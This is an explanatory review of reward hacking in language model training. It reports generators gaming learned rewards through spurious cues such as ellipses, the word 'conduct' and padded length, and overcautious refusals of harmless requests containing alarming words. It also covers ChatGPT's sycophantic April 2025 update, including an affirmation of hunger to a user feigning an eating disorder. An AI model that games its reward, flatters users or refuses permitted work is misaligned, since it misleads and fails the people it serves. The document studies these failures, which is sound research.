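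The second experiment had no labeling mistakes. The researchers used 200,000 valid grids and 200,000 random invalid ones. Nearly all the invalid grids (99.9%) repeated a number among the last nine, so a classifier could do very well by checking only for that. Its test accuracy was 99.9%. These are the generator's outputs in the first 1,500 training steps, with their average reward in parentheses:

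| Last nine numbers | Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|
| No repetition | 9,638 (0.999) | 123,645 (0.983) |
| Repetition | 0 | 13,053 (0.670) |

Of the outputs without a repetition, 92.8% were invalid, and these scored almost as high as the valid ones. A valid Sudoku has no repetition in any row, so the absence of repetition in one row is real evidence of validity, but it is far from sufficient. The classifier did not need to learn anything more to tell random invalid grids from valid ones.

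### Ellipses and "conduct"

The same thing happened with real translations from Chinese to English. Pang and colleagues used a public collection of translations in which experts had marked the errors to train a scorer to predict whether each token was error-free. The experts had found no error in 98.3% of the ellipses ("..."), so the scorer rated ellipses highly. After reinforcement learning, more than three-quarters of the generator's translations contained an ellipsis. Its score on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, fell from 23.1 before reinforcement learning to at most 21.0 afterward.

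Other training runs led to other cues. In one, the generator kept using "conduct", a word that made up only 0.01% of the tokens in the annotated data and was marked as error-free about 95% of the time. It wrote that countries "have been able to conduct the evidence", where the source was about reporting evidence of a virus. In another run, it kept using "in accordance with". The researchers suspect that banning these words would have led the generator to others, perhaps less conspicuous ones.

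### Texts the reward model never saw

Pang and colleagues' remaining experiments concern gaps in the reward model's training data. In a third Sudoku experiment, every training grid ended in 1. The classifier wrongly accepted one of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 1, but 659 of 1,000 that ended in another number. Reinforcement learning again pushed the average reward above 0.8, while fewer than 10% of the generated grids were valid.

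In a summarization task, the generator had to write a summary faithful to every article in a group. The reward model had learned to judge faithfulness from summaries of at least seven tokens, but more than 90% of the trained generator's summaries had only one or two. Such short summaries contain almost no information, so they don't contradict the articles, and the reward model's training data had no examples showing that they are useless.

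The researchers also used BLEURT, a program trained on expert ratings to score translations, as the reward for translating German into English. The average BLEURT score on test sentences rose from 63.9 to 65.5, but the long translations became more and more repetitive over the course of training, even with a strong KL penalty. Long, repetitive translations were extremely rare in BLEURT's training data. For long source texts, translations in which more than 40% of three-word sequences were repeats scored 42.7 on average, slightly above the 42.3 for those with little repetition.

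These experiments show that such failures can happen but don't measure how often they do. The generators were small, and in the Sudoku experiments the researchers chose the β that gave the highest learned reward, which favors exploitation. They acknowledge that a larger β might have given more valid grids. The final 7 was also a stronger cue than most in real data, because every training grid that had it carried the same label.

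### Overoptimization

Researchers had often noticed that too much optimization makes text worse, but they seldom measured the effect because human judgments are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a large "gold" reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on the labels. They then optimized generators against the smaller models and tracked the gold model's scores for the generated text.

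The gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, the curves were close to

best-of-N: gold score = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − b · ln d)

where a and b depend on the reward model and the method. By the best-of-N formula, the entire gain is gone at four times the KL divergence of the peak. For reinforcement learning this happens at about 7.4 times. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher peaks, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models hardly beat chance. The best-of-N formula, fitted on N up to 1,000, also predicted the results up to 60,000.

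Random noise in the reward model cannot explain the decline. If the errors were Gaussian and unrelated to quality, choosing high-scoring texts would select partly for quality and partly for errors that raise the score, but more optimization would never lower quality. If quality and error had equal variances, half of the apparent gain would be real. Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mainly from texts unlike those in the reward model's training data. A feature that correlates with quality in the training data, such as length, may stop doing so in extreme texts.

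Methods that train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also described these methods' results, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score.

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. Adding one did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. It only kept the generator from drifting as far, much like stopping training early, which is still useful if training would otherwise continue past the peak gold score. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

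### When errors are extreme

A KL penalty's guarantees depend on how common very large errors in the reward are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the reward as true quality plus an error. It distinguishes light-tailed errors, whose probability falls at least exponentially with their size, from heavy-tailed ones, whose probability falls more slowly.

Suppose reward errors are heavy-tailed, with a 1/t³ chance that the error in a text's reward exceeds t. An error above a million then occurs in one text out of 10¹⁸. A generator that writes such a text once in 10,000 times raises the average reward by at least about 100, but its KL divergence from the reference model is only about 0.003. The other 9,999 texts are no better than before. With Gaussian rewards of standard deviation 1, the same increase would take a KL divergence of 5,000. Kwa and colleagues prove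 that under heavy-tailed errors, some generators have an arbitrarily high reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence without any gain in quality. Training won't necessarily find these generators.

For light-tailed errors that are independent of quality, they proved the opposite: as β approaches zero, true quality increases without limit, provided it has no upper bound. In two open reward models they examined, rewards looked roughly Gaussian in most tests. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The best they found were so improbable that using one in 1% of texts would produce a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

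The independence condition probably fails in practice. Gao and colleagues saw quality decline, which shouldn't happen with light-tailed, independent errors. Kwa and colleagues suggest that texts with large errors tend to have low quality, as the Sudokus ending in 7 did. Even if errors average out, a reward model that makes large errors only on mediocre texts will give its highest scores to the mediocre texts it overrates. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why reinforcement learning from human feedback has worked as well as it has.

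Optimization may also create heavy tails that don't show up in random samples. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) describes a deliberate attack on a reward model. Under a KL penalty, an independent gold score rose sharply and then collapsed. The score typically rose and leveled off under a penalty based on Rényi divergence, which gives more weight than KL does to texts whose probability has grown the most. The difference may be smaller in ordinary training, which searches less aggressively for a reward model's weaknesses.

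### Rewards that are right on ordinary texts

A reward model can rank most of the reference model's texts correctly and still fail under optimization. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. Two have a probability of 49% each, and the reward ranks them correctly. The third has a probability of 2%, the lowest quality and the highest reward. The reward correlates with quality on samples from the reference model, but strong optimization selects the third output.

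Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build a definition of reward hacking on this pattern. The learned reward must have a positive correlation ρ with the true reward on the reference model's behavior, and hacking occurs if optimizing it makes the true reward lower than the reference model's. They prove a lower bound on the true improvement, with both rewards in units of their standard deviations under the reference model:

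true improvement ≥ (1/ρ) · (learned improvement − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²))

Here χ² (chi-squared) is another measure of distance, the average of π/π_ref − 1 over the texts that the steered model writes. If the expression in parentheses is positive, the true reward must have improved.

Suppose the correlation is 0.9 and the steered model differs from the reference model only in how often it uses the stock phrase. If the phrase goes from 1% of texts to 3%, the subtracted term is about 0.09. If it goes to 60%, the term is about 2.6, so the bound guarantees nothing unless the learned reward has risen by more than 2.6 standard deviations. Even a high correlation on ordinary texts therefore guarantees less and less, quickly, as the output shifts.

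The bound suggests penalizing χ² instead of the KL divergence. A text that has become 100 times as probable adds 4.6 to the KL average each time it appears, but 99 to the χ² average. Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two penalties on a language model, with a larger reward model supplying the "true" reward:

| Training | Median true reward |
|---|---|
| Reference model | 16.37 |
| No penalty | 9.16 |
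| KL penalty | 16.81 |
| χ² penalty | 16.94 |

Each penalty prevented the collapse. The difference between them is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty, so this experiment gives little reason to prefer χ² for language models. The table shows each method at its best penalty strength, which the researchers needed the true reward to find. A developer who has only the learned reward cannot choose the strength this way.

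*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests whether a penalty on the size of the training gradient could replace the KL penalty, which penalizes distance from a reference model. The KL penalty worked fairly well in its experiments. With the strongest reward model, a KL penalty combined with resets of the reference model did slightly better than gradient regularization.

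### Best-of-N as a form of optimization

Picking the best of N texts changes the distribution of outputs too, although no parameters change. Researchers commonly calculate its KL divergence from the reference model as

ln N − (N − 1)/N

which is 1.8 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that this is only an upper limit. Suppose a model can give just two answers, each with a probability of 50%. However large N is, best-of-N can at most choose the better answer every time, for a KL divergence of ln 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without end. For long texts the formula is nearly exact, because each individual text is so improbable that the N samples almost never include the same one twice.

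Best-of-N can make a cue at most N times more common, because each of the N samples has the same chance of containing it as any other text from the reference model. With N = 16, a phrase found in 1% of texts can reach no more than 16%, even if the reward model ranks texts containing it above all others. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. At β = 0.05, a reward bonus of 0.5 for the same phrase raises its share above 99% in the reinforcement learning solution.

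For a moderate bonus, best-of-N stays well below its ceiling. If the rest of the reward is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and the phrase adds 0.5, the phrase's share of outputs rises from 1% to about 2% at N = 16 and to between 4% and 5% at N = 1,000. Reinforcement learning with the same KL divergence gives similar figures, about 3% and 5%. The main difference is that reinforcement learning can reach a much larger KL divergence. With this reward, β = 0.1 gives about 50, which no practical number of samples could match.

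KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-N, because some changes to a generator increase it without affecting the reward. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence than best-of-N to reach the same gold score, and also to pass the peak gold score. At equal learned scores, the two methods' gold scores were more similar, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

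### How much optimization the labels can support

More comparisons make a reward model safer to optimize against, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive an upper limit on the true gain from M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K. Leaving out a factor for how many of the compared answers are relevant to a given prompt, it is approximately

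true gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2M)))

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimization cannot increase the guaranteed limit, and the generator risks fitting the reward model's errors. The proof treats the true rewards of different texts as independent Gaussian numbers, which is a strong simplification.

To test the formula, the researchers had a reward model with 70 billion parameters label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on them, and searched for the N at which best-of-N gave the highest gold score. That highest score grew roughly in line with the square root of ln M, where M is the number of comparisons. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, and the two fits were indistinguishable for the smallest reward models. Both fitted much better than growth in proportion to M or its square root. By the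 formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 roughly doubles the useful KL divergence and raises the possible gain by about 40%.

The result also held when the researchers added random noise to the labels and when they simulated KL-regularized training by reweighting samples. They didn't train generators with reinforcement learning or use human labels. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold model that supplied the labels also scored the results, so a spurious cue in its scores would count as quality. If human annotators consistently mark down a dialect, collecting more of their comparisons makes the reward model predict that mistake with more confidence and makes a larger KL divergence look safe.

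## What preference reward models favor: length, flattery, format and mainstream dialect

Optimization magnifies the cues a reward model has learned, so researchers have tried to find out which cues real reward models contain. They use counterfactual pairs, in which they change one feature of an answer while keeping the content, and check which version gets the higher score. Ordinary preference data can't isolate a feature this way because longer answers, for example, often contain more information too.

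### Measuring one feature at a time

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with a question about the benefits of exercise. The plain answer is "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight." The jargon version begins "Physical activity facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis through systolic/diastolic regulation" and goes on to discuss body fat in the same style. The two answers mean roughly the same thing, so a higher score for the second suggests that the reward model favors technical wording.

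A language model writes these pairs, and its rewriting may change more than the intended feature. The researchers therefore have it rewrite each answer twice, first to add the feature and then to remove it. They compare the two rewritten versions, so both include any general effect of rewriting.

They calculate two figures for each feature:

skew = share of pairs in which the altered answer gets the higher score

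miscalibration = share of pairs in which the reward model and the majority of human raters choose differently

A high skew isn't necessarily a mistake, since people may like the change too, so the researchers compare it with the skew of the human votes. But the reward model and the raters can have equal skews and still disagree on individual pairs. If each chose the jargon version in 50 of 100 pairs, but never in the same pair, their skews would match and the miscalibration would be 100%.

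Skew also measures only how often one response outscores another, not by how much. If a reward model added just 0.01 to the score of every list and nothing else differed, its skew would be 100%, though such a small bonus would hardly matter unless steering was very strong.

### Five features compared with human choices

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested how length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness affect four open reward models, all trained on a public preference dataset from the developer Skywork. For each feature, they used 100 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair altered, and three people judged each pair. On average, the reward models scored the altered answer higher in more than 60% of cases, and their choices differed from the human majority's in about 40%.

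The results differed a great deal by feature. The reward models chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%. They chose the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people. They preferred the vague answer about 61% of the time, and on both jargon and vagueness they disagreed with people in more than half of the pairs. They chose lists 89.5% of the time, but people chose them at a similar rate, and the two disagreed in only about 13% of pairs.

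People chose the flattering answer about half the time, and the reward models chose it less often. Three commercial language models used as judges chose it in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs. A developer who replaced human raters with such judges could therefore introduce a bias toward flattery that the human labels didn't have.

Some of the measured disagreement is noise in the human votes. The researchers counted a unanimous vote as 100% agreement and a two-to-one vote as 67%, so three people voting at random would average 75%. Agreement was 72% on length and 74% on flattery. It was higher on vagueness (86%), but those raters were three of the researchers, because the questions required expert knowledge.

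Across the five features, the average correlation between the amount of a feature and the choice of answer was −0.12 for human labels and +0.36 for those of a strong reward model. People were slightly less likely to choose an answer with more of these features, while the reward model was clearly more likely to.

### What the training data contained

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source in 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection. When only one of the two answers was a list, the list was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, that answer was chosen 54.4% of the time.

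These rates correspond to score advantages of 0.64 and 0.18 under the Bradley–Terry formula. If a reward model learned exactly these bonuses, KL-regularized training at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of a list by about 600 and the odds of jargon by about 6. An imbalance that looks harmless in the data can therefore greatly change what the generator writes.

Jargon had a slight advantage in the training data, but raters mostly disliked it in the counterfactual pairs. In ordinary answers, technical terms probably often come with expert content, which the counterfactual pairs hold constant. The reward models apparently learned to reward the terms themselves.

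Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models may turn small imbalances in their training data into stronger preferences. Their evidence is a correlation, and the preferences could come partly from the language models the reward models were built on. Retraining on counterfactual pairs weakened the preferences, but it could do so whatever their origin.

### How length came to dominate the reward

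Researchers studied length earlier than the other features. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained reward models on three preference datasets and then used them in reinforcement learning:

| Dataset | Longer answer preferred | Correlation of reward with length | Average tokens before and after | Reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (general questions, human labels) | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 → 230 | 2% |
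| Stack (technical questions, upvotes) | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| RLCD (dialogue, automatic labels) | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 → 94 | 27% |

For the last column, the researchers grouped the generator's answers by length and measured how much the reward rose within each group. On WebGPT the reward hardly rose within groups, so nearly all of the gain came from longer answers.

A 55.7% preference for longer answers can lead to a correlation of 0.72 between score and length if the reward model has learned little else. A win rate of 55.7% corresponds to a score advantage of only 0.23, but the correlation also depends on how much the score varies for other reasons. Suppose the part of the score that depends on length has a standard deviation of 0.2, and the part that depends on everything else the model has learned does too. The correlation is then 0.2 / √(0.2² + 0.2²), or 0.71.

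Singhal and colleagues tracked each training pair and found that the reward models gave close to even odds on most of them. Their confident predictions usually favored the longer answer, and most of their confident mistakes were on pairs in which the shorter answer was labeled as better.

The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length:

reward = 1 − | length / target length − 1 |

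Language models imitating human judges compared the resulting answers with the generator's answers from before reinforcement learning. Answers from generators trained on the formula won 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons on the three datasets, while answers from those trained on the learned rewards won 58%, 58% and 63%.

Length-only training must have improved more than length, so a preference for long answers among the judges can't fully explain its win rates. When the researchers had the original generator write eight answers and kept the longest, it won only 48%, 57% and 52% of the time, although on two of the datasets these answers were longer than those from length-only training. The KL penalty may have contributed, since without it the win rates for length-only training fell to 53%, 58% and 51%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the generator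 had to reach the target length with more descriptive text.

In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) measured length bias by taking pairs of different answers and rewriting them to be longer or shorter without changing the meaning. They counted a pair as length-biased if more than half of these rewrites reversed the reward model's ranking, which happened in 47.4% of 49,861 pairs. They had selected pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer, so the figure doesn't apply to preference data in general. Some reversals may also have occurred because the two original scores were so close that almost any edit would have changed the order.

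### What changed in newer reward models

Developers have since tried to remove length bias. *One Bias After Another* tested four recent reward models, including the one then leading the *RewardBench 2* ranking, and an older one built on the language model DeBERTa. The first two columns of figures show how often each model scored a correct solution to a school math problem higher than an incorrect one. The padded solutions averaged 477 words, while the concise and incorrect ones averaged between 170 and 185.

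| Reward model | Correct solution concise | Correct solution padded | Accuracy lost through hedging | Sides with a mistaken user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 24% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 31% |

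The older reward model could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, but it usually ranked the correct solution higher when that solution was padded. For the newer models, padding the correct solution instead lowered accuracy by 8 to 25 points, so they often ranked a short wrong solution above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to discourage wordiness and apparently overcorrected.

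To test for overconfidence, the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers, which lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6 points on average. A wrong answer should score higher when it is hedged, but the models usually preferred the unhedged version of wrong answers also. On the math questions, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the hedged version less than 1% of the time. Human labels could be one source of this bias, since Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers noticed the fewest errors in the most assertive answers.

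The last column shows sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. The researchers added a sentence in which the user suggested a wrong answer. They counted only questions that the reward model had ranked correctly without the suggestion, so the model evidently had the information to reject it. The five models still favored the user's wrong answer in 24 to 63% of cases.

The order of a question's options also affected the scores. When the researchers moved the correct option among positions A to D, accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 1 to 28 points, depending on the reward model and the test. The older reward model favored the last option, and the newer ones tended to favor the first.

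Finally, the researchers tested whether reward models prefer particular language models' writing styles, using 4,800 answers, ten language models and the correlation described earlier. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. The researchers roughly estimate that this kind of style is associated with about 1% of the variation in reward rankings on average and 4 to 16% in the stronger cases.

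### When the cue is partly informative

Some users want long answers, and some like a warm tone. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that a longer answer may be more informative. In their datasets, the longer answer won somewhat more than half the time, but when the content stayed the same, Bharadwaj's raters chose the longer version in only a third of pairs. Both results make sense if people value the extra information that usually comes with length, but not length itself.

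Similarly, the newer reward models penalized padding in the math test, but their rewards for the answers in *RewardBench 2* still rose with length, with rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.47. Kim and colleagues therefore count a preference for a longer answer as bias only if its content is no better than the shorter answer's.

Removing an informative cue altogether can make a reward model less accurate. Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often. The correlation between reward and length disappeared, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On the Stack data, however, reinforcement learning with a balanced reward model gave shorter answers that the simulated judges preferred. Agreement with the user is similarly hard to remove because users are often right. *One Bias After Another* found that an attempt to subtract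 it from the reward also reduced agreement with users who had suggested the correct answer.

But an informative cue can become uninformative during training. For example, a generator rewarded for writing more can add words without adding content.

Differences in taste cause another problem. Suppose 55% of users prefer a warm answer and 45% a neutral one. A reward model that learns this correctly gives warmth a bonus of 0.2. If half of the reference model's answers are warm, training at β = 0.1 raises the share to 88%. The reward model is right about the average user, but the generator now gives most users in the minority the style they like less.

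### African American English

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models for bias against African American English (AAE), which they call African American Language. They translated 1,843 sets of prompts and answers from RewardBench, the predecessor of *RewardBench 2*, into AAE using software that applies rules of grammar and pronunciation.

The first test measured how often each reward model ranked the better answer higher when the prompt and both answers were in the same dialect. Accuracy was about 4 percentage points lower in AAE on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models. The models must have been worse at judging the AAE answers themselves, because a fixed deduction for AAE would lower both scores equally and leave their ranking unchanged. One model scored a refusal higher when the prompt was "What is my partner's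 iPhone PIN?" but scored an answer that revealed the PIN higher when the prompt and answers were in AAE ("What my partner iPhone PIN?").

The researchers then compared the two versions of each answer directly. All 17 reward models gave higher average scores to mainstream English, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations, which is roughly a medium to large difference by the usual conventions.

Part of this preference may be a reaction to clumsy translation. Reviewers rated the pronunciation software's output 4.7 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.0 for naturalness. One translated answer asked the user to "uploat" some test results. A reward model might penalize such a word as a typo, regardless of what it had learned about AAE. The same problem affects the accuracy test. Testing mainstream text with equally many odd spellings as a control would help separate the effect of the dialect from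 that of unusual text.

Mire and colleagues also used 2,365 pairs in which people had written both the mainstream English and the AAE versions. On these pairs, six reward models favored mainstream English, nine favored AAE, and two showed no significant preference. The strongest preference for mainstream English was 0.34 standard deviations, and the strongest for AAE was 0.65.

These pairs have weaknesses too. Most are tweets, which are unlike chatbot answers, and the researchers had to score them without a prompt. In most pairs, the AAE text is the original and the mainstream text is the translation, the reverse of the machine-translated set. If reward models simply scored translated text lower, they would favor mainstream English in the machine-translated set and AAE in this one. Six models favored mainstream English in both, so translation can't be the whole explanation.

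In a separate analysis of the human-written texts, nine of the 17 reward models tended to give lower scores to texts that more closely resembled AAE by an automatic measure. But this analysis compares texts on different subjects, so it is weaker evidence of a dialect preference than the pairs are. The researchers recommend gathering chatbot answers written in both dialects by AAE speakers, which would be a better test than either existing collection.

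### Steering replies away from the user's dialect

Reward models favor mainstream answers even when the user writes in AAE. Mire and colleagues gave 17 reward models AAE prompts, and all 17 scored mainstream answers higher than AAE answers, by 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations. That gap was only slightly smaller than with mainstream prompts, where it was 0.39 to 0.96.

This test used the machine translations, so awkward wording may again explain part of the preference. The researchers measured scores but did not train a generator on them. If the preference is real, a KL penalty would be a weak defense, for the reason given earlier.

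It isn't obvious that a chatbot should answer in AAE. Mire and colleagues cite research in which AAE speakers rated an AAE chatbot as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one using standard English. They argue that AAE speakers should have a say in whether chatbots use the dialect. A reward model that lowers the score of every AAE answer would take that choice away, even from users who explicitly want AAE.

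### Harmless requests with alarming words

Chatbots sometimes refuse a harmless request because it contains an alarming word. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program. In *EVOREFUSE* (2025), a Llama model from Meta refused a request about a cake recipe containing words such as "dangerous" and "explode", then answered it when the researchers substituted neutral words. Replacing one word of a harmless request with a synonym lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight models in *Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026).

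Training data can tie a model's refusals to a single word. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained five versions of a model on the same 256 harmful requests, choosing one word for each version, such as "drug", "kill" or "steal". In the training data, answers to requests containing that word included a statement of refusal, while the other answers gave only reasons. Each version became less willing to answer harmless requests containing its word, but its responses to other requests changed little.

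Ordinary wording can have the same effect. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) removed the harmful part of harmful training requests. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents, for example, became one about retrieving documents legally. Before safety training, a Llama model refused about 4% of the harmless versions. After training on refusals mixed with ordinary helpful answers, it refused 71%. It refused 45% of versions reworded to be less like the originals, so similarity to the training requests mattered.

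The models in both experiments learned by imitating written refusals. Xue and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, but with a fixed rule as the reward, so neither experiment involved a learned score. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) does use a reward model. For harmless prompts, it averages a Skywork reward with the score of a language model that discourages refusals. This may reduce refusals, but it doesn't show that the Skywork reward model reacts to alarming words.

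Evidence on whether reward models favor refusals is mixed. The harmlessness reward model described earlier gave high scores to refusals of a question about yogurt, even though the question contains no alarming word. Verhoeven and colleagues found that their reward models favored compliance by default. In an example from Mire and colleagues, a user asked where to have a sick dog euthanized, and a reward model preferred a refusal to a helpful answer only when both answers were in AAE. The word "euthanize" was in the prompt both times, so it can't explain the difference.

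Counterfactual pairs could test the link directly. One would score the same refusal and the same helpful answer after two prompts, one about how to "kill" a Python process and one about how to "stop" it, and calculate

(refusal score − answer score, with "kill") − (refusal score − answer score, with "stop")

A clearly positive result across many such prompts would mean the learned score itself favors refusal when the alarming word is present. If the result were close to zero but the chatbot still refused more often after "kill", the more likely cause would be the written refusals it was trained to imitate.

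## Cases in which a spurious cue reached a chatbot

Anyone can test a public reward model, but companies keep the rewards used to train their chatbots private, so outsiders rarely learn what caused a chatbot's bad habit. OpenAI has published explanations of two such habits in ChatGPT, flattery in April 2025 and frequent mentions of goblins that lasted into 2026. Researchers at Anthropic have deliberately created a case to test whether a model that learns to exploit some errors in a reward will exploit others.

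### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!* (2025) cites a Bloomberg report in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations about hunger pangs. The reply included "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger".

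OpenAI saw the problem that weekend. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback but gave few details of the training. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, disclosed that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

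An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the total reward is a weighted average of two scores. For a flattering answer, the main reward subtracts 0.2 and the click reward adds 0.4. The net effect of flattery is then

click reward weighted 20%: 0.8 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 0.4 = −0.08

click reward weighted 40%: 0.6 × (−0.2) + 0.4 × 0.4 = +0.04

With β = 0.1 and both scores unchanged, the first set of weights cuts the odds of a flattering answer by more than half, and the second raises them by about half.

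### Why the checks missed the flattery

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard tests of behavior. The results looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. This test counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences, and how much people used the chatbot. A model trained partly on clicks should do well on a test that counts them, so the good result was weak evidence that the model had improved.

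Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to block a release over bad behavior even if the metrics look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

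In *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI never promised to stop using clicks as a reward. He also wants the expert testers to be able to veto a release, though he grants that OpenAI's new policy comes close to this. He quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks any use of thumbs-up data is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. Another commentator, John Pressman, complains that OpenAI explained how it should have caught the problem but did not explain in detail how the training produced it.

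### How strong the case against the clicks is

OpenAI showed that it added a click reward and that the updated model was more sycophantic. It inferred that the reward contributed to the sycophancy, and called this an "early assessment". OpenAI has not reported repeating the training without the click reward, which would test the inference directly.

Experiments with 2,405 participants, published in *Science* and described in *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), provide independent evidence that people reward flattery. Advice that validated people's behavior made them more certain they were right and less willing to repair a conflict, yet they preferred and trusted the validating assistants more. OpenAI's claim that its main reward had opposed flattery is also plausible, since the open reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose flattering answers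 less often than people did.

But the same review also supports another explanation. OpenAI also meant its April update to improve ChatGPT's personality, which might have made the model more agreeable even without the click reward. When other researchers fine-tuned five language models, including GPT-4o, to sound warmer, the models' error rates on consequential tasks were 10 to 30 percentage points higher, and they agreed with false beliefs more often.

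### Goblins and the "Nerdy" personality

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar. While OpenAI was investigating the chatbot's verbal habits, a safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to count them too. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase did not seem alarming at the time, but the words became much more common with GPT-5.4. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) collects phrases that users reported, including "because ovens are filthy little goblins".

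Many of the goblin mentions came from conversations in which the user had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. Its system prompt told the model to be "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in all other conversations.

OpenAI argues that an internet fad would have spread more evenly. In *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, the blogger andreea replies that the word could have come from the internet and become common because of the reward. The uneven figures also don't show that training was responsible, since the Nerdy prompt calls for playful language and people who choose it may talk more about fantasy games.

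### Comparing answers to the same task

OpenAI then used its coding tool Codex to compare how rewards scored two groups of answers that the model had written during reinforcement learning: those containing "goblin" or "gremlin", and answers to the same task that contained neither word. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it gave higher scores to the answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

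Comparing answers to the same task rules out one explanation for the higher scores, that goblins come up mostly in tasks where scores are high anyway. It doesn't isolate the effect of the word, because an answer with a goblin in it may be more playful throughout, and the reward was supposed to favor playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with a plainer word in otherwise identical answers, as in the counterfactual pairs described earlier, would show how much the word itself raised the score. OpenAI has not said how many datasets it examined or how large the advantage was, but even a small advantage could matter if the steering was strong.

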